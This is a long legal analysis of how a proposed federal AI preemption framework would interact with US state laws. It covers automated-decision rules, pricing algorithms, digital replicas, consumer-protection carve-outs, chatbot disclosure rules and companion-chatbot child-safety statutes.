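Consumer Finance Monitor wrote that California's rules, like Colorado's original Act, "could be rendered unenforceable" if Congress broadly barred states from regulating AI development. The clause on lawful uses seems to fit California's rules better. Their opt-out lets an applicant avoid the technology altogether, so a business may have to run a human process alongside the automated one. Applicants have no equivalent right to refuse a human decision and require an automated one. California could reply that a business can usually avoid offering the opt-out by letting people appeal to a qualified human reviewer. A business can also avoid the rules entirely if each decision is made by a human who understands the output and can overrule it.

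The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (TRAIGA) has been in force since January 1, 2026. Apart from its rules for state agencies, it mostly forbids developing or deploying AI for certain harmful purposes, including unlawful discrimination, encouraging suicide or crime, and producing child sexual abuse material. The state has to prove intent, and an unequal effect on different groups is not enough by itself. Texas does not require businesses to audit their systems or assess them every year.

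Ropes & Gray lists Texas beside Colorado as a state with an algorithmic accountability statute, but the clause on lawful uses would affect the two laws very differently. Intentional discrimination in hiring is illegal even without AI, so the ban in Texas's law, TRAIGA, on using AI for it does not burden a lawful activity. TRAIGA's ban on developing AI for that purpose is more vulnerable. If Congress barred states from all regulation of AI development, Texas could still punish employers for using a hiring model designed to reject women, but it could no longer prohibit a company from building one.

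### Chatbots as therapists and lawyers

The laws discussed so far let businesses use AI on certain conditions, but some states forbid certain uses outright, mainly in licensed professions. Kraus notes that Nevada and Illinois have extended their bans on unlicensed therapy to AI chatbots. Ropes & Gray expects the framework's proposals, if enacted, to affect the validity of state laws on mental-health chatbots, but does not say whether either statute would be preempted.

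Selling therapy without a license is illegal. If the comparison treats a chatbot as an unlicensed person, the activity is unlawful without AI and the clause does not preempt the ban. But an unlicensed person can qualify for a license, and Kraus notes that neither state offers a chatbot any way to obtain one, so the two cases are not fully comparable.

Both states also restrict licensed therapists. In Illinois they may use AI for scheduling, billing and, with the client's consent, some record keeping, but not for therapeutic conversations with clients. Suppose a psychologist wants a chatbot to ask patients each evening whether they have practiced their breathing exercises, and to encourage those who are struggling. She could lawfully phone each of them herself. If the chatbot's encouragement counts as therapy, Illinois completely bans using AI for this lawful activity. The statute would therefore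 be fairly safe from preemption when enforced against an unlicensed company, but vulnerable when enforced against the psychologist. Illinois would have to argue that the burden is not undue because of the risk to patients.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, suggested in an interview that the administration would also use the clause against state laws "banning particular verticals", meaning whole lines of business. According to Kraus, Kratsios was responding to New York's bill S7263, which would make chatbot operators liable if their products engaged in the unauthorized practice of certain professions, such as law.

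Kratsios's view is hard to reconcile with the framework's wording. S7263 covers conduct that would already be illegal for an unlicensed person, so it uses nearly the same comparison as the White House, with the opposite result.

The remark makes more sense if the activity is the customer's. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether her landlord can keep her deposit. Without AI, she could lawfully look up the answer in a library book or ask her brother. If S7263 led the operator to block the question, New York would have burdened her lawful activity. The clause refers to "Americans' use of AI", which supports focusing on the tenant. But the operator might still be practicing law without a license by answering her. The framework gives no basis for choosing between the tenant's activity and the operator's, and that choice would determine whether most laws on licensed professions are preempted.

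A judge interpreting a statute would give little weight to a remark in an interview. The remark matters more to the people negotiating the bill, who now know that the administration wants the clause to cover professional bans.

### Pricing algorithms

Laws on pricing software raise a similar problem, because competitors can legally arrive at the same price in some ways but not in others. Two landlords who agree to raise their rents violate antitrust law, but they normally do not if each independently decides to match the other's advertised rents. Software that collects data from both landlords and recommends a rent to each falls somewhere between these two cases.

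California's AB 325, in force since January 1, 2026, stays close to traditional antitrust law. It forbids competitors from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. Such an agreement is already illegal without software. AB 325 also forbids anyone from coercing a business into adopting the algorithm's price, which may go a little beyond what was illegal before. It defines an algorithm as "any methodology" that uses competitors' data to influence prices, which could include analysis done by hand. The law should fairly easily avoid preemption under the clause.

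New York's 2025 law on rental software goes further. If landlords knowingly or recklessly set rents on the advice of a program that coordinates prices among them, the law treats them as having agreed not to compete, and a prosecutor does not need separate proof of a deal. The landlords could argue that each of them could lawfully study the market and follow it without the software. New York would answer that the software coordinates their rents, which they could not lawfully do in person. Whether the preemption clause applies therefore depends on whether using the same program amounts to an agreement, which antitrust lawyers dispute.

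New York also requires many sellers to disclose when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set the price. A car dealer who quotes a higher price after looking at a customer's watch has no such duty. The disclosure therefore burdens automated pricing, but it is only one sentence long.

### Copies of voices and faces

Kilpatrick expects the framework to preempt laws in Arkansas, California, Illinois, New York and Tennessee against the unauthorized distribution or commercial use of digital replicas, which are AI-generated copies of a person's voice or appearance. This is one of the firm's more surprising conclusions, because misusing someone's likeness can be illegal even when no AI is involved.

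In the 1980s, the singer Bette Midler refused to perform in a Ford commercial, and the advertising agency hired one of her former backup singers to imitate her. A federal appeals court held in 1988 that Midler could sue under California law. If an agency made the same commercial with a voice model today, it would commit the same legal wrong as if it had hired a human imitator. Under the framework's wording, a state that forbids the AI version is therefore not burdening a lawful activity.

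Kilpatrick does not explain how the clause on lawful uses would apply to these five laws. It seems to base its conclusion on its broad estimate of preemption. The White House asks Congress only to "consider" a federal replacement, with exceptions for parody, satire, news reporting and other protected expression. Even without a federal replacement, older rights like Midler's should survive as general law.

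The clause threatens replica laws more when they go beyond those older rights. An impressionist may imitate a senator on stage, so a state could not easily forbid a comedian to play an AI imitation there. Tennessee's 2024 law is easier to defend because it protects a person's voice against imitation by any means, including by human mimics. But it also covers companies that distribute tools whose main purpose is making unauthorized copies, and those companies could invoke the framework's protections for developers instead.

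Kilpatrick describes another kind of replica law, in California and Illinois, as prohibiting the use of an AI copy to do work that the person would otherwise have done. Under both statutes, a contract clause allowing such a copy is generally unenforceable if it does not reasonably describe how the producer will use the copy and if the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it.

Of the replica laws, these two fit the White House's complaint best. A film producer can lawfully replace an actor with a stunt double or an understudy without meeting any of these conditions. But the producer can comply by describing the intended use in a few lines of the contract, so the states would have a strong argument that the burden is not undue.

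## Laws of general applicability on consumers and fraud

The first carve-out in Section VII of the White House framework would let states keep enforcing "laws of general applicability" against companies and people that build or use AI, "including particular laws" on children, fraud and consumer protection. Several of the laws discussed so far might depend on this carve-out. Lawyers disagree about whether a consumer-protection law still qualifies if it names AI.

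### The phrase in religious-freedom cases

Lawyers know the phrase "general applicability" best from cases about religion. In *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), a drug rehabilitation organization had fired two men for taking peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus, at a Native American Church ceremony. Oregon, which banned peyote for everyone, refused them unemployment benefits. The Supreme Court ruled for the state, holding that the First Amendment does not excuse believers from a neutral, generally applicable law, even one that forbids part of their worship.

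A law that fails this test survives only if the government proves that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Hialeah, Florida, lost under that standard in 1993. It had banned animal sacrifice after a Santeria church announced plans to open there. The ordinances did not name the church, but they allowed so many other ways of killing animals that they applied to almost nobody else. In 2021 the Court added that a law is not generally applicable if it permits secular conduct that undermines the government's interest in a similar way.

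Just Security presumes that the White House took its phrase from constitutional doctrines like this one. The test would then be whether a law singles out AI rather than religion. A ban on false advertising would be generally applicable because it applies whether the seller or a chatbot writes the advertisement, but a law requiring labels only on AI-written advertisements would not be.

The Hialeah case suggests a stricter test, in which judges check whether a neutrally worded law is actually aimed at AI. Tennessee's 2024 voice law, the ELVIS Act, could well fail this test. Its wording is not limited to AI, but legislators passed it because AI had made copies of singers' voices so convincing. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, uses the Act to show how little experts agree on what “generally applicable” means. He is also unsure about laws that were not written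 with AI in mind but burden it more than other technologies. He is more confident about California's SB 53, which a court would probably not consider generally applicable because it imposes new duties specifically on AI companies.

Failing the test would have different consequences here than in a religion case. A state could not save its AI law by proving a compelling reason for it, because the framework includes no such defense. The law would lose the protection of the carve-out, but a company challenging it would still have to show that it imposed an undue burden or did something that Section VII prohibits.

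### Two readings of "including particular laws"

Suppose a state requires debt collectors to tell people when the voice on the phone is an AI. Collecting debts is lawful, and the rule applies only to collectors who use AI. On a narrow reading of the carve-out, the word "including" introduces examples of general laws, so the carve-out protects the state's ordinary consumer-protection statute but not the AI rule. On a broad reading, it protects consumer-protection and fraud laws even when they single out AI, so the rule survives.

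Steptoe (2026) describes the carve-out broadly, listing general laws, child-safety laws, consumer-protection laws and fraud laws as separate categories that Congress would not preempt. Nelson Mullins, in National Law Review, says states would keep their authority over fraud and consumer protection under "broad exceptions". Both firms summarize the carve-out without defending either reading, and neither says that a consumer law written for AI would survive. Nelson Mullins also calls the boundary "undefined and untested" and leaves open whether Colorado's original AI Act regulated AI development or protected consumers.

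Cooper and colleagues treat consumer-protection and fraud laws as generally applicable, which is closer to the narrow reading. Kraus warns that "general applicability" is a legal term of art that in some contexts describes a law that affects a field without deliberately targeting it. If the White House meant that, he writes, the carve-out "may be narrower than it appears". Just Security also reads the carve-out narrowly, expecting general laws to survive provided that states do not amend them to single out AI.

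The best support for the broad reading is the word "particular", which is an odd way to describe a general law. But it may just mean "certain", and "including" normally introduces members of the group already named. The broad reading would also undo much of the preemption the White House wants, since legislators can describe almost any AI law as protecting consumers. Colorado's 2024 Act, the only state law the executive order names, was part of the state's consumer-protection code. Ballard Spahr's *From Principles to Policy* (2026) cautions that broadly worded exceptions could sharply limit preemption in practice and preserve the patchwork of state rules. The White House therefore seems more likely to have intended the narrow reading, although Congress could choose the broad one.

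### Similar exceptions in earlier laws and bills

The exception for generally applicable laws has a precedent in ERISA, the 1974 federal statute on employee benefits, which overrides most state laws relating to benefit plans but exempts "any generally applicable criminal law of a State". Just Security therefore goes too far in arguing that the exception "has no pedigree in preemption statutes". Several courts have read ERISA's exception narrowly. They have allowed states to prosecute theft from a plan, for example, but not to enforce a criminal law written specifically for employers who fail to pay into one.

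The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, the federal law on junk email, contains the same idea. It overrides state statutes that expressly regulate commercial email but keeps state laws "not specific to electronic mail", such as trespass, contract and tort law. It also keeps state bans on deception in commercial email, even those that apply only to email, and other state laws to the extent that they concern fraud or computer crime. Congress could copy this model if it wanted AI-specific fraud laws to survive.

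General laws need an exception like this. In the 1992 case on airfare advertising, the states argued that they could apply their ordinary consumer-protection laws to airlines because the Airline Deregulation Act overrode only laws written for airlines. The Supreme Court disagreed. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research center, has proposed an AI statute modeled on that Act that would keep "general, technology-neutral laws". The statute would have to exempt them more clearly than the Act did.

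The White House's more immediate model was probably the 2025 moratorium. The version the U.S. House passed that May exempted requirements under "a generally applicable law" if the law imposed them "in the same manner" on other systems with comparable functions. For example, a state could have required all software that recommends drug doses to keep a log, but could not have required this only of software that uses AI. The House text did not mention undue burdens, but it allowed states to enforce any provision that carried a criminal penalty.

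Zweifel-Keegan, in *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules*, read a draft of this exception as exempting technology-neutral laws on subjects such as civil rights and consumer protection. Goodwin's *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025) described it similarly, but predicted litigation over "a plethora of state laws". The House also drafted the exception poorly. It joined the conditions with "and", so that, read literally, a law also had to have the main purpose and effect of making AI easier to adopt, which no fraud statute has. The House presumably meant the conditions to be separate exceptions.

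The Senate compromise between Blackburn and Cruz added the requirement that general laws address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". It listed examples of general laws, including those on deceptive practices and on a person's voice or likeness. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, concluded from the punctuation that the requirement applied to the whole list. They thought the ELVIS Act would probably fail it, because nearly all of the Act's burden falls on AI companies. Protecting that law was one of Blackburn's main reasons for negotiating.

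R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* disputed that this condition created a large loophole. It predicted the opposite problem, that states would "contort" the exception to pass laws that regulate AI without calling it AI.

In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*, Senator Cantwell argued that the compromise would preempt state robocall laws, because they treat telemarketers who use automatic dialers differently from those who have people make the calls. Arkansas has had such a law since 1981. Cantwell opposed the moratorium and was reading it about as broadly as she could. A robocall law might have survived under the House's version, which compared AI systems with other machines rather than with people, because the law treats an AI dialer the same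 as a simple one.

| Text | General laws it spares | A consumer law that names the technology |
|---|---|---|
| CAN-SPAM Act, enacted in 2003 | Laws not specific to email | Survives to the extent that it concerns deception, fraud or computer crime |
| House moratorium, 2025 | Laws that treat AI and comparable systems in the same manner | Blocked, unless it carries a criminal penalty |
| Blackburn-Cruz compromise, 2025 | Laws that address AI without an undue or disproportionate burden | Probably blocked |
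| White House framework, 2026 | Apparently all | Disputed |

The White House's carve-out includes neither the House's comparison nor the compromise's limit on burdens. A general privacy law that costs AI companies far more than anyone else would probably survive under the framework. Arnold and Bullock thought such a law might have lost its exemption under the compromise, though they did not find the compromise clear. Bullock later found no preemption case that does much to explain what "generally applicable" would mean for AI.

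### What states could still enforce

Under either reading, the carve-out protects the states' main general laws. R Street lists laws on unfair and deceptive practices, civil-rights laws, the power to order product recalls, and common-law remedies such as negligence suits. An employer whose hiring model illegally rejects older applicants would still be liable under a state law against age discrimination, just as if a manager had rejected them.

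Attorneys general rely most on laws against unfair and deceptive practices, which every state has in some form. These laws are worded broadly enough to cover false claims about chatbots as well as other consumer products. The law firm Troutman (2026) advises companies that state regulators "need not wait for bespoke legislation to act" and says that attorneys general are paying particular attention to AI products sold as substitutes for licensed professionals.

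Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies on January 8, 2026. The company runs Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented personalities. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) called the suit the first chatbot-harm case brought by a state. Route Fifty's *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026) reports that Coleman alleges violations of the state's consumer-protection and data-privacy acts, among other laws. He wants the court to forbid deceptive or unfair acts in the "creation, design, promotion, and distribution" of the app.

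The carve-out would clearly protect the part of this case about promotion. The part about creation and design is less secure, because an order to redesign a chatbot could require the company to retrain the model, and the ban on state regulation of AI development might block such an order. A fine for lying to customers would be much easier to defend. Nelson Mullins expects the line between AI development and general consumer protection to be "the central fight" if Congress enacts the proposal.

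By October, Character Technologies was in bankruptcy. Forty attorneys general asked for protections for users' private conversations in any sale of the business, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Several states had been investigating the company for possible violations of consumer-protection and privacy law. The attorneys general also pointed out that the company had voluntarily restricted minors' access to some features, so a buyer could lift the restrictions. A state can use a general law to punish a company for treating customers unfairly, but the company may not have to adopt a specific safeguard until a court orders it or the company agrees to it.

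The cases against OpenAI also rest largely on what the company told the public. Florida sued it and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI aggressively marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave users dangerous medical advice and helped some of them plan killings. Eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) filed separate suits on October 14, but Bernard and Hendrix found that the states shared lawyers and that their complaints contained long identical passages. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*, the core allegation is that OpenAI broke laws on unfair and deceptive trade practices by advertising its products as safe while rushing its safety testing. Oregon filed its own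 suit over child safety in November (Campbell, *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*, 2026).

Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued in October are Republicans, so preempting these cases would have been awkward for the White House. The courts have not yet decided whether the allegations are true, but the states do not need a statute that mentions AI if they can prove that OpenAI deceived its customers.

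Some statutes are only partly general. The Senate Commerce Committee names 17 states, including Kentucky, whose privacy laws let people opt out of automated profiling. Zweifel-Keegan expected the 2025 moratorium to block such provisions and leave the rest of each privacy law in force, if courts could separate them. A court applying the narrow reading of the White House's carve-out could divide the laws in the same way. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel 2025), written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, rated it only "possible" that the moratorium would void Texas's privacy act because of its opt-out, since a court might decide that the act regulated AI only incidentally.

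### Chatbot disclosure laws

Kilpatrick expects the framework to preempt chatbot-notice rules in California, Colorado, New York, Utah and Maine. These rules are a hard case because misleading customers is an ordinary consumer-protection problem, but most of the rules apply only to AI.

Utah's 2024 law required certain businesses to tell consumers when they were interacting with generative AI, and other businesses to do so if asked. Utah narrowed the law in 2025. Maine bars companies from using a chatbot in a way that would mislead a consumer into thinking it is human, unless they clearly disclose that it is not. Colorado repealed its disclosure rule this year along with the rest of its 2024 AI Act.

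New York and California also regulate companion chatbots, which maintain a personal relationship with the user. Compliance Hub's *Kentucky Becomes First State to Prosecute AI Chatbot* reports that New York requires a notice that the companion is an AI, repeated every three hours, and a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts. Penalties can reach $15,000 a day. California's SB 243 requires disclosures and reporting, and Kelley Drye's *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal and Legislative Scrutiny* expects other states to use it as a model.

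Two assessments of the 2025 drafts agree with Kilpatrick's conclusion. Haykel thought the House and Senate proposals would likely void Utah's law. Cantwell said the Blackburn-Cruz compromise would affect chatbot notices because the laws requiring them "are only directed to AI systems". That reasoning would also apply to the White House framework on the narrow reading of its carve-out. On the broad reading, a rule against misleading customers would clearly count as consumer protection.

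Even on the narrow reading, a chatbot notice requirement might survive, because complying costs so little that a state could argue the burden is not undue. New York's suicide protocol requirement would be harder to defend that way, because a company has to build and maintain the protocol.

Losing a disclosure law would also matter less in some states than in others. Suppose customers of a furniture store in Maine mistake its chatbot for a member of staff. If Congress preempted Maine's chatbot law, the attorney general could still sue under the state's general law against unfair and deceptive practices. But the store could reply that the mistake did not lead anyone to buy anything, and the state might have to prove that the deception mattered to customers, which the chatbot law does not require. New York's general law is a poorer substitute for its suicide protocol requirement, because a companion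 app can respond badly to a suicidal user without deceiving anyone.

Maine could try to keep its rule by rewriting it to forbid any business from misleading customers about whether they are communicating with a person. The new rule would cover recorded voices and scripted programs as well as AI. It would qualify as general if courts looked only at the text, but perhaps not if they followed the Hialeah case and asked why Maine had passed it. R Street predicted this kind of redrafting.

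Since 2019, California has banned using online bots to deceive people into thinking they are dealing with a human in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The law defines a bot as an automated account, whether or not it uses AI. It therefore treats AI like other software but unlike a human salesperson, and the framework does not specify which comparison determines whether a law is generally applicable.

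### Bias audits

A related problem, according to Just Security, is that laws requiring audits of automated hiring tools, like New York City's, can be seen as either general or specific to AI. They aim to prevent discrimination, which is illegal however an employer chooses its staff, but their text applies only to automated tools. The White House does not indicate whether the aim or the text matters, and Just Security expects the industry to challenge every such law as not generally applicable. An analysis reported by PYMNTS goes by the text, warning that the framework threatens "AI-specific" requirements such as bias assessments in New York and Colorado.

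Judging a law by its aim would exempt far too many laws from preemption. SB 53 could then count as a general law because it serves the ordinary aim of protecting the public from dangerous products. Judging a law by its text alone would also produce odd results. Illinois amended its Human Rights Act to cover discrimination by AI in employment, much of which was already illegal. Haykel thought the 2025 drafts would likely void that amendment, so Illinois could have lost a provision because it spelled out what the state's general law already implied.

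The Cato Institute, which favors relying on general laws, has suggested a compromise in which Congress could clarify that a state does not lose the exemption merely by updating an existing law to include violations committed with AI. This would protect most of the Illinois ban on discrimination but not New York City's audit requirement, which is a new duty rather than an update of an old one.

A city could make its audit law general by requiring employers to check every selection method, including interviews, for bias each year. The law would then cover thousands of employers that do not use AI, and many would object to the cost. Supporters of technology-neutral laws could see that as an advantage, because legislators would have to decide whether the audits were worth imposing on everyone. The city could answer that it has good reason to start with software, which can repeat the same mistake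 at every employer that buys it.

### Whether existing law reaches AI

Just Security's main objection to the carve-out is that companies can take contradictory positions on whether general law covers AI. Industry advocates oppose AI-specific bills by arguing that general law already provides enough protection. When someone sues under that law, developers argue that it does not cover AI, as they have in the suits over chatbots and suicide. If developers won that argument after Congress had preempted AI-specific laws, a state chatbot statute meant to close the gap could be preempted too.

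Defendants normally use every available defense, and product-liability law still covers cars when a carmaker contests a claim about faulty brakes. A defense limits a law's reach only if courts accept it. The Cato Institute points out that judges have used existing professional rules to punish lawyers who filed briefs containing cases invented by AI. It also quotes a 2023 statement by Rohit Chopra, then director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, that "there is no AI exemption to the laws on the books."

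The objection is weak against claims of deception. OpenAI can dispute that its statements about ChatGPT's safety were false, but it would struggle to argue that consumer law does not apply to them, because the company, not the model, made them. The objection is much stronger against negligence and product liability claims, which can depend on whether old legal categories fit a chatbot.

A state can often close a gap in its laws without naming AI. If a court held that chatbots were services outside product-liability law, legislators could extend that law to all consumer software. The same rule would then cover tax programs and chatbots, so it would qualify for the carve-out on either reading. But the state might have to wait years for a ruling that revealed the gap, and this approach works badly when the danger is specific to AI. For example, a few companies make chatbots that encourage lonely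 teenagers to confide in them for months. To reach those companies, the state would have to expose every maker of consumer software to new lawsuits.

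## State laws that protect children

Several states have passed laws on chatbots that act as companions to teenagers, and the Trump administration has repeatedly promised to leave state child-safety laws alone. In December 2025, just before the president signed Executive Order 14365, his AI adviser David Sacks said states could still regulate for child safety, according to MRC Free Speech America (2025). Fortune (2026) reported in June that the White House had said it would not target state laws protecting children. But the framework may protect fewer of these laws than the administration promised in the order.

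### What the order promised and what the framework offers

In an order published in the Federal Register, President Trump told his advisers not to propose preempting "otherwise lawful State AI laws" on child safety. The White House framework mentions state child-protection laws twice, and both passages refer to general applicability.

| Text | State laws it would spare | A law written only for chatbots |
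|---|---|---|
| Executive order, Section 8 | "State AI laws relating to" child safety protections, if otherwise lawful | Spared |
| Framework, Section I | "Generally applicable laws protecting children", such as bans on child sexual abuse material | Probably not spared |
| Framework, Section VII | "Laws of general applicability", "including particular laws to protect children" | Disputed |

The order's promise mattered mainly for laws that single out AI, because an ordinary law against exploiting children is not an AI law. Section I of the framework protects nearly the opposite group, laws that apply whether or not anyone uses AI. Section VII may protect more laws, because "particular laws to protect children" could include a chatbot statute. But that depends on how the word "including" is read, which is also disputed for fraud and consumer laws, and the wording of Section I favors the narrow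 reading.

One possible interpretation, according to Kraus, is that the White House wants to leave "AI-focused child safety laws open to preemption". He says this would "somewhat conflict" with the order. Carson (2026), a former congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, treats the narrow reading as settled in *How the AI Framework Breaks Trump's Promise to Kids, Artists and Communities*. Child-safety experts told The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that they feared a state law might lose its protection merely by referring to data, AI or algorithms.

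The order's exclusion was probably meant to be broad. Pfefferkorn (2025) noted in *Well, At Least the Anti-States' Rights AI EO Spares AI-CSAM Laws*, a post for a Stanford research center, that the exclusion refers to "child safety protections" in general, not just to abuse material. She suspected that the drafters chose those words to include chatbot bills too.

Formally, the exclusion limits only the advisers' legislative proposal, not the Justice Department's task force, the Commerce Department's list of onerous laws or the conditions on broadband money. Pfefferkorn expected officials to apply the exclusion to all three anyway, because suing states over child protection would look terrible and the government lacked the staff to challenge every state AI law.

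There has been little chance to test her prediction. The Commerce Department had not published its list as of June, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The Justice Department took no side on whether to block Minnesota's nudification ban, which in any case protects adults as well as children.

President Trump stated in the order that it creates no enforceable rights, so nobody could sue the White House for proposing less than the order promised, including state legislators who relied on that promise.

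Some conservatives prefer the framework's narrower wording. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that the framework "gets the balance of state and federal responsibilities right", because age verification and similar rules are especially hard to implement state by state. That is a good argument for a single national system of age checks, but a weaker one for national rules on crisis-hotline referrals or reminders that a chatbot isn't human, because a company can usually follow the strictest state's rule everywhere.

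### Abuse material and design codes

Of the state laws discussed here, criminal laws on AI-generated child sexual abuse material are the least likely to be preempted. Kilpatrick reports that every state except Alaska, Colorado, Massachusetts, Ohio and Vermont has updated its criminal law to cover such images. The firm concludes that legislation following the framework "explicitly" would not preempt these statutes.

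Just Security expects general laws to survive only if states do not amend them to single out AI, yet 45 states changed their criminal laws specifically to cover AI. The White House wants to preserve bans on abuse material "even where such material is generated by AI". A very strict reader could limit this to older bans that happen to cover AI images, but no lawyer quoted here does so. The White House's position therefore gives some support to the Cato Institute's suggestion that a state should be able to update a general law for AI without losing the exemption.

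These laws also cause little trouble for the AI industry because, as Pfefferkorn explains, states mostly enforce them against the person who makes or shares an image, not the company whose model produced it. Congress has passed similar laws. The Take It Down Act of 2025 outlaws publishing sexual deepfakes of adults or minors without consent, and using a computer to create abuse material depicting real children has been a federal crime for almost three decades.

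A state would have a harder time penalizing the developer. If someone used an image model to make illegal pictures, fining the model's developer could be seen as punishing it for someone else's crime, which the White House wants to forbid. Carson adds that a state could punish users for sharing abuse material but could not inspect a model before release to check its training data for it, because that would regulate AI development. He compares this to letting families sue an airline after a crash while forbidding anyone to test the planes.

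Age-appropriate design codes are a little less certain to survive. These laws require online services to consider children's interests in their design, for example through privacy settings. Kilpatrick lists codes in California, Maryland, Nebraska, Vermont and South Carolina, and notes that they apply to all online services. Kilpatrick calls it "likely, although not explicit" that the White House means to spare the codes, along with states' general data-protection laws as they relate to children.

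The codes fit the carve-out well because they apply the same rules to games, video sites and chatbots. Requiring a company to turn off location tracking for children would be ordinary enforcement of a general law. An order to retrain a chatbot to stop flattering children would be more vulnerable to preemption, as in Kentucky's suit against Character Technologies.

### What the companion-chatbot laws require

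The main dispute is over companion-chatbot laws, because they protect children but apply only to AI. California, New York, Washington and Oregon all require operators to have a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and the protocol must include referring them to a crisis service. The states' rules on notices, minors and lawsuits differ more.

| | California | New York | Washington | Oregon |
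|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 2026 | November 5, 2025 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Notice that the companion is an AI | If a reasonable person would be misled | For everyone, at the start and every three hours | For everyone, at the start and every three hours | If a reasonable person would think it human |
| Repeated notice for minors | Every three hours, with a reminder to take a break | Same as for adults | Every hour | Every three hours, with a reminder to take a break |
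| Limits on simulated romance with minors | None beyond its rules on sexual content | None | Yes | Yes |
| Enforcement | Lawsuits by injured users | State penalties | Attorney general and private lawsuits | Lawsuits by injured users only |

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's "social needs" and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts customer-service bots, most voice assistants, and video-game characters that can discuss only the game. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Operators must also warn all users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

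From July 1, 2027, operators in California must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they made. Injured users can already sue for an injunction, attorney's fees, and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

The main duties in New York's law include no special rules for children. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires a notice to every user, though the one at the start of a conversation need not appear more than once a day. The suicide protocol in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* also covers users of any age.

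Governor Bob Ferguson signed Washington's law on March 24, 2026, four days after the White House released the framework, according to the law firm Hunton. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) has the longest list of protections for minors. Besides sexual content, operators must take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques", such as:

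- praising a child excessively to create an emotional attachment;
- acting lonely or hurt when a child wants to end the conversation;
- encouraging a child to keep secrets from parents;
- asking a child to buy something to maintain the relationship.

These rules apply if the operator aims the chatbot at minors or knows that the user is a minor. Washington's suicide protocol must also cover signs of eating disorders.

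Oregon's governor signed Senate Bill 1546 a week after Ferguson signed Washington's law, according to BillSponsor's *Oregon Senate Bill 1546* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) compares the three states' laws. Oregon defines a companion chatbot by its behavior, including whether it remembers personal details and asks unprompted questions about emotional subjects. The law's rules for minors apply even if the operator only has "reason to believe" that a user is under 18. If someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral, the operator's protocol must provide for further intervention based on clinical best practices. The law firm Miller Nash notes that only injured users can enforce the law, because it gives the attorney general no role.

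Idaho and Nebraska also passed companion-chatbot laws in 2026, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). By mid-May, Georgia's governor had signed one that bars AI systems from simulating romantic relationships with children, according to the Georgia Senate Press Office's *Majority Leader Jason Anavitarte Applauds Signing of SB 540* (2026). Tech Policy Press (2026) found a broader shift in that year's state laws toward child safety, data centers and consumer protection, which it attributes partly to federal preemption efforts. If legislators chose child safety because the order seemed to exempt it from preemption, the framework's narrower wording would expose the laws they passed to preemption.

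### Would the chatbot laws survive?

Kilpatrick expects legislation based on the framework to preempt the rules that California and New York apply to companion chatbots used by minors, such as periodic reminders that the chatbot isn't a person. The firm's alert doesn't mention the Washington and Oregon laws, but its reasoning would apply at least as strongly to them, since both states regulate what compan、chatbots say to children in more detail. Washington's legislators wrote in the law that companion chatbots are "uniquely capable of imitating empathy, affection, or intimacy". That may be a good reason to regulate them, but it makes it hard to argue that the law is generally applicable.

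Several other readers think the White House would spare child-safety laws as a group. Steptoe includes them in its broad list of spared laws. Nelson Mullins, in National Law Review, says the framework "deliberately preserves state authority" over child safety. MultiState makes the strongest claim, that the administration asked Congress not to preempt state rules protecting children from harmful chatbots. The framework does not make that request in those words, and none of the three explains why a chatbot statute would count as generally applicable.

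New York's companion chatbot law could be preempted even if Congress spared every child-safety law, because it protects users of all ages. Kilpatrick describes the law as having stricter requirements for users known to be minors, but the sections on notices and suicide protocols contain none. New York could argue that the law relates to child safety because many users of companion chatbots are teenagers. An operator would answer that almost any consumer law protects some children.

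California's and Washington's laws are easier to divide than New York's. Both contain severability clauses, so a court could uphold Washington's hourly notices for minors and strike down its notices every three hours for adults. New York's law also has a severability section, according to the contents list in the New York State Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Models* (2025), but it has no separate rules for children that a court could uphold.

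Outside the carve-out, a chatbot law's fate would depend partly on the clause on lawful uses, which would affect the rules differently:

- **Sexual content.** An adult who urged a child to engage in sexual conduct could already face prosecution, so forbidding a chatbot to do so mostly does not burden a lawful activity.
- **Notices.** No human has to announce every hour that he is human, so this burden falls only on AI, though it is a cheap one.
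- **Emotional manipulation.** A human friend may lawfully tell a teenager that he will be lonely when she leaves. Washington forbids a chatbot to do the same, and an operator might have to change how its product talks to comply.

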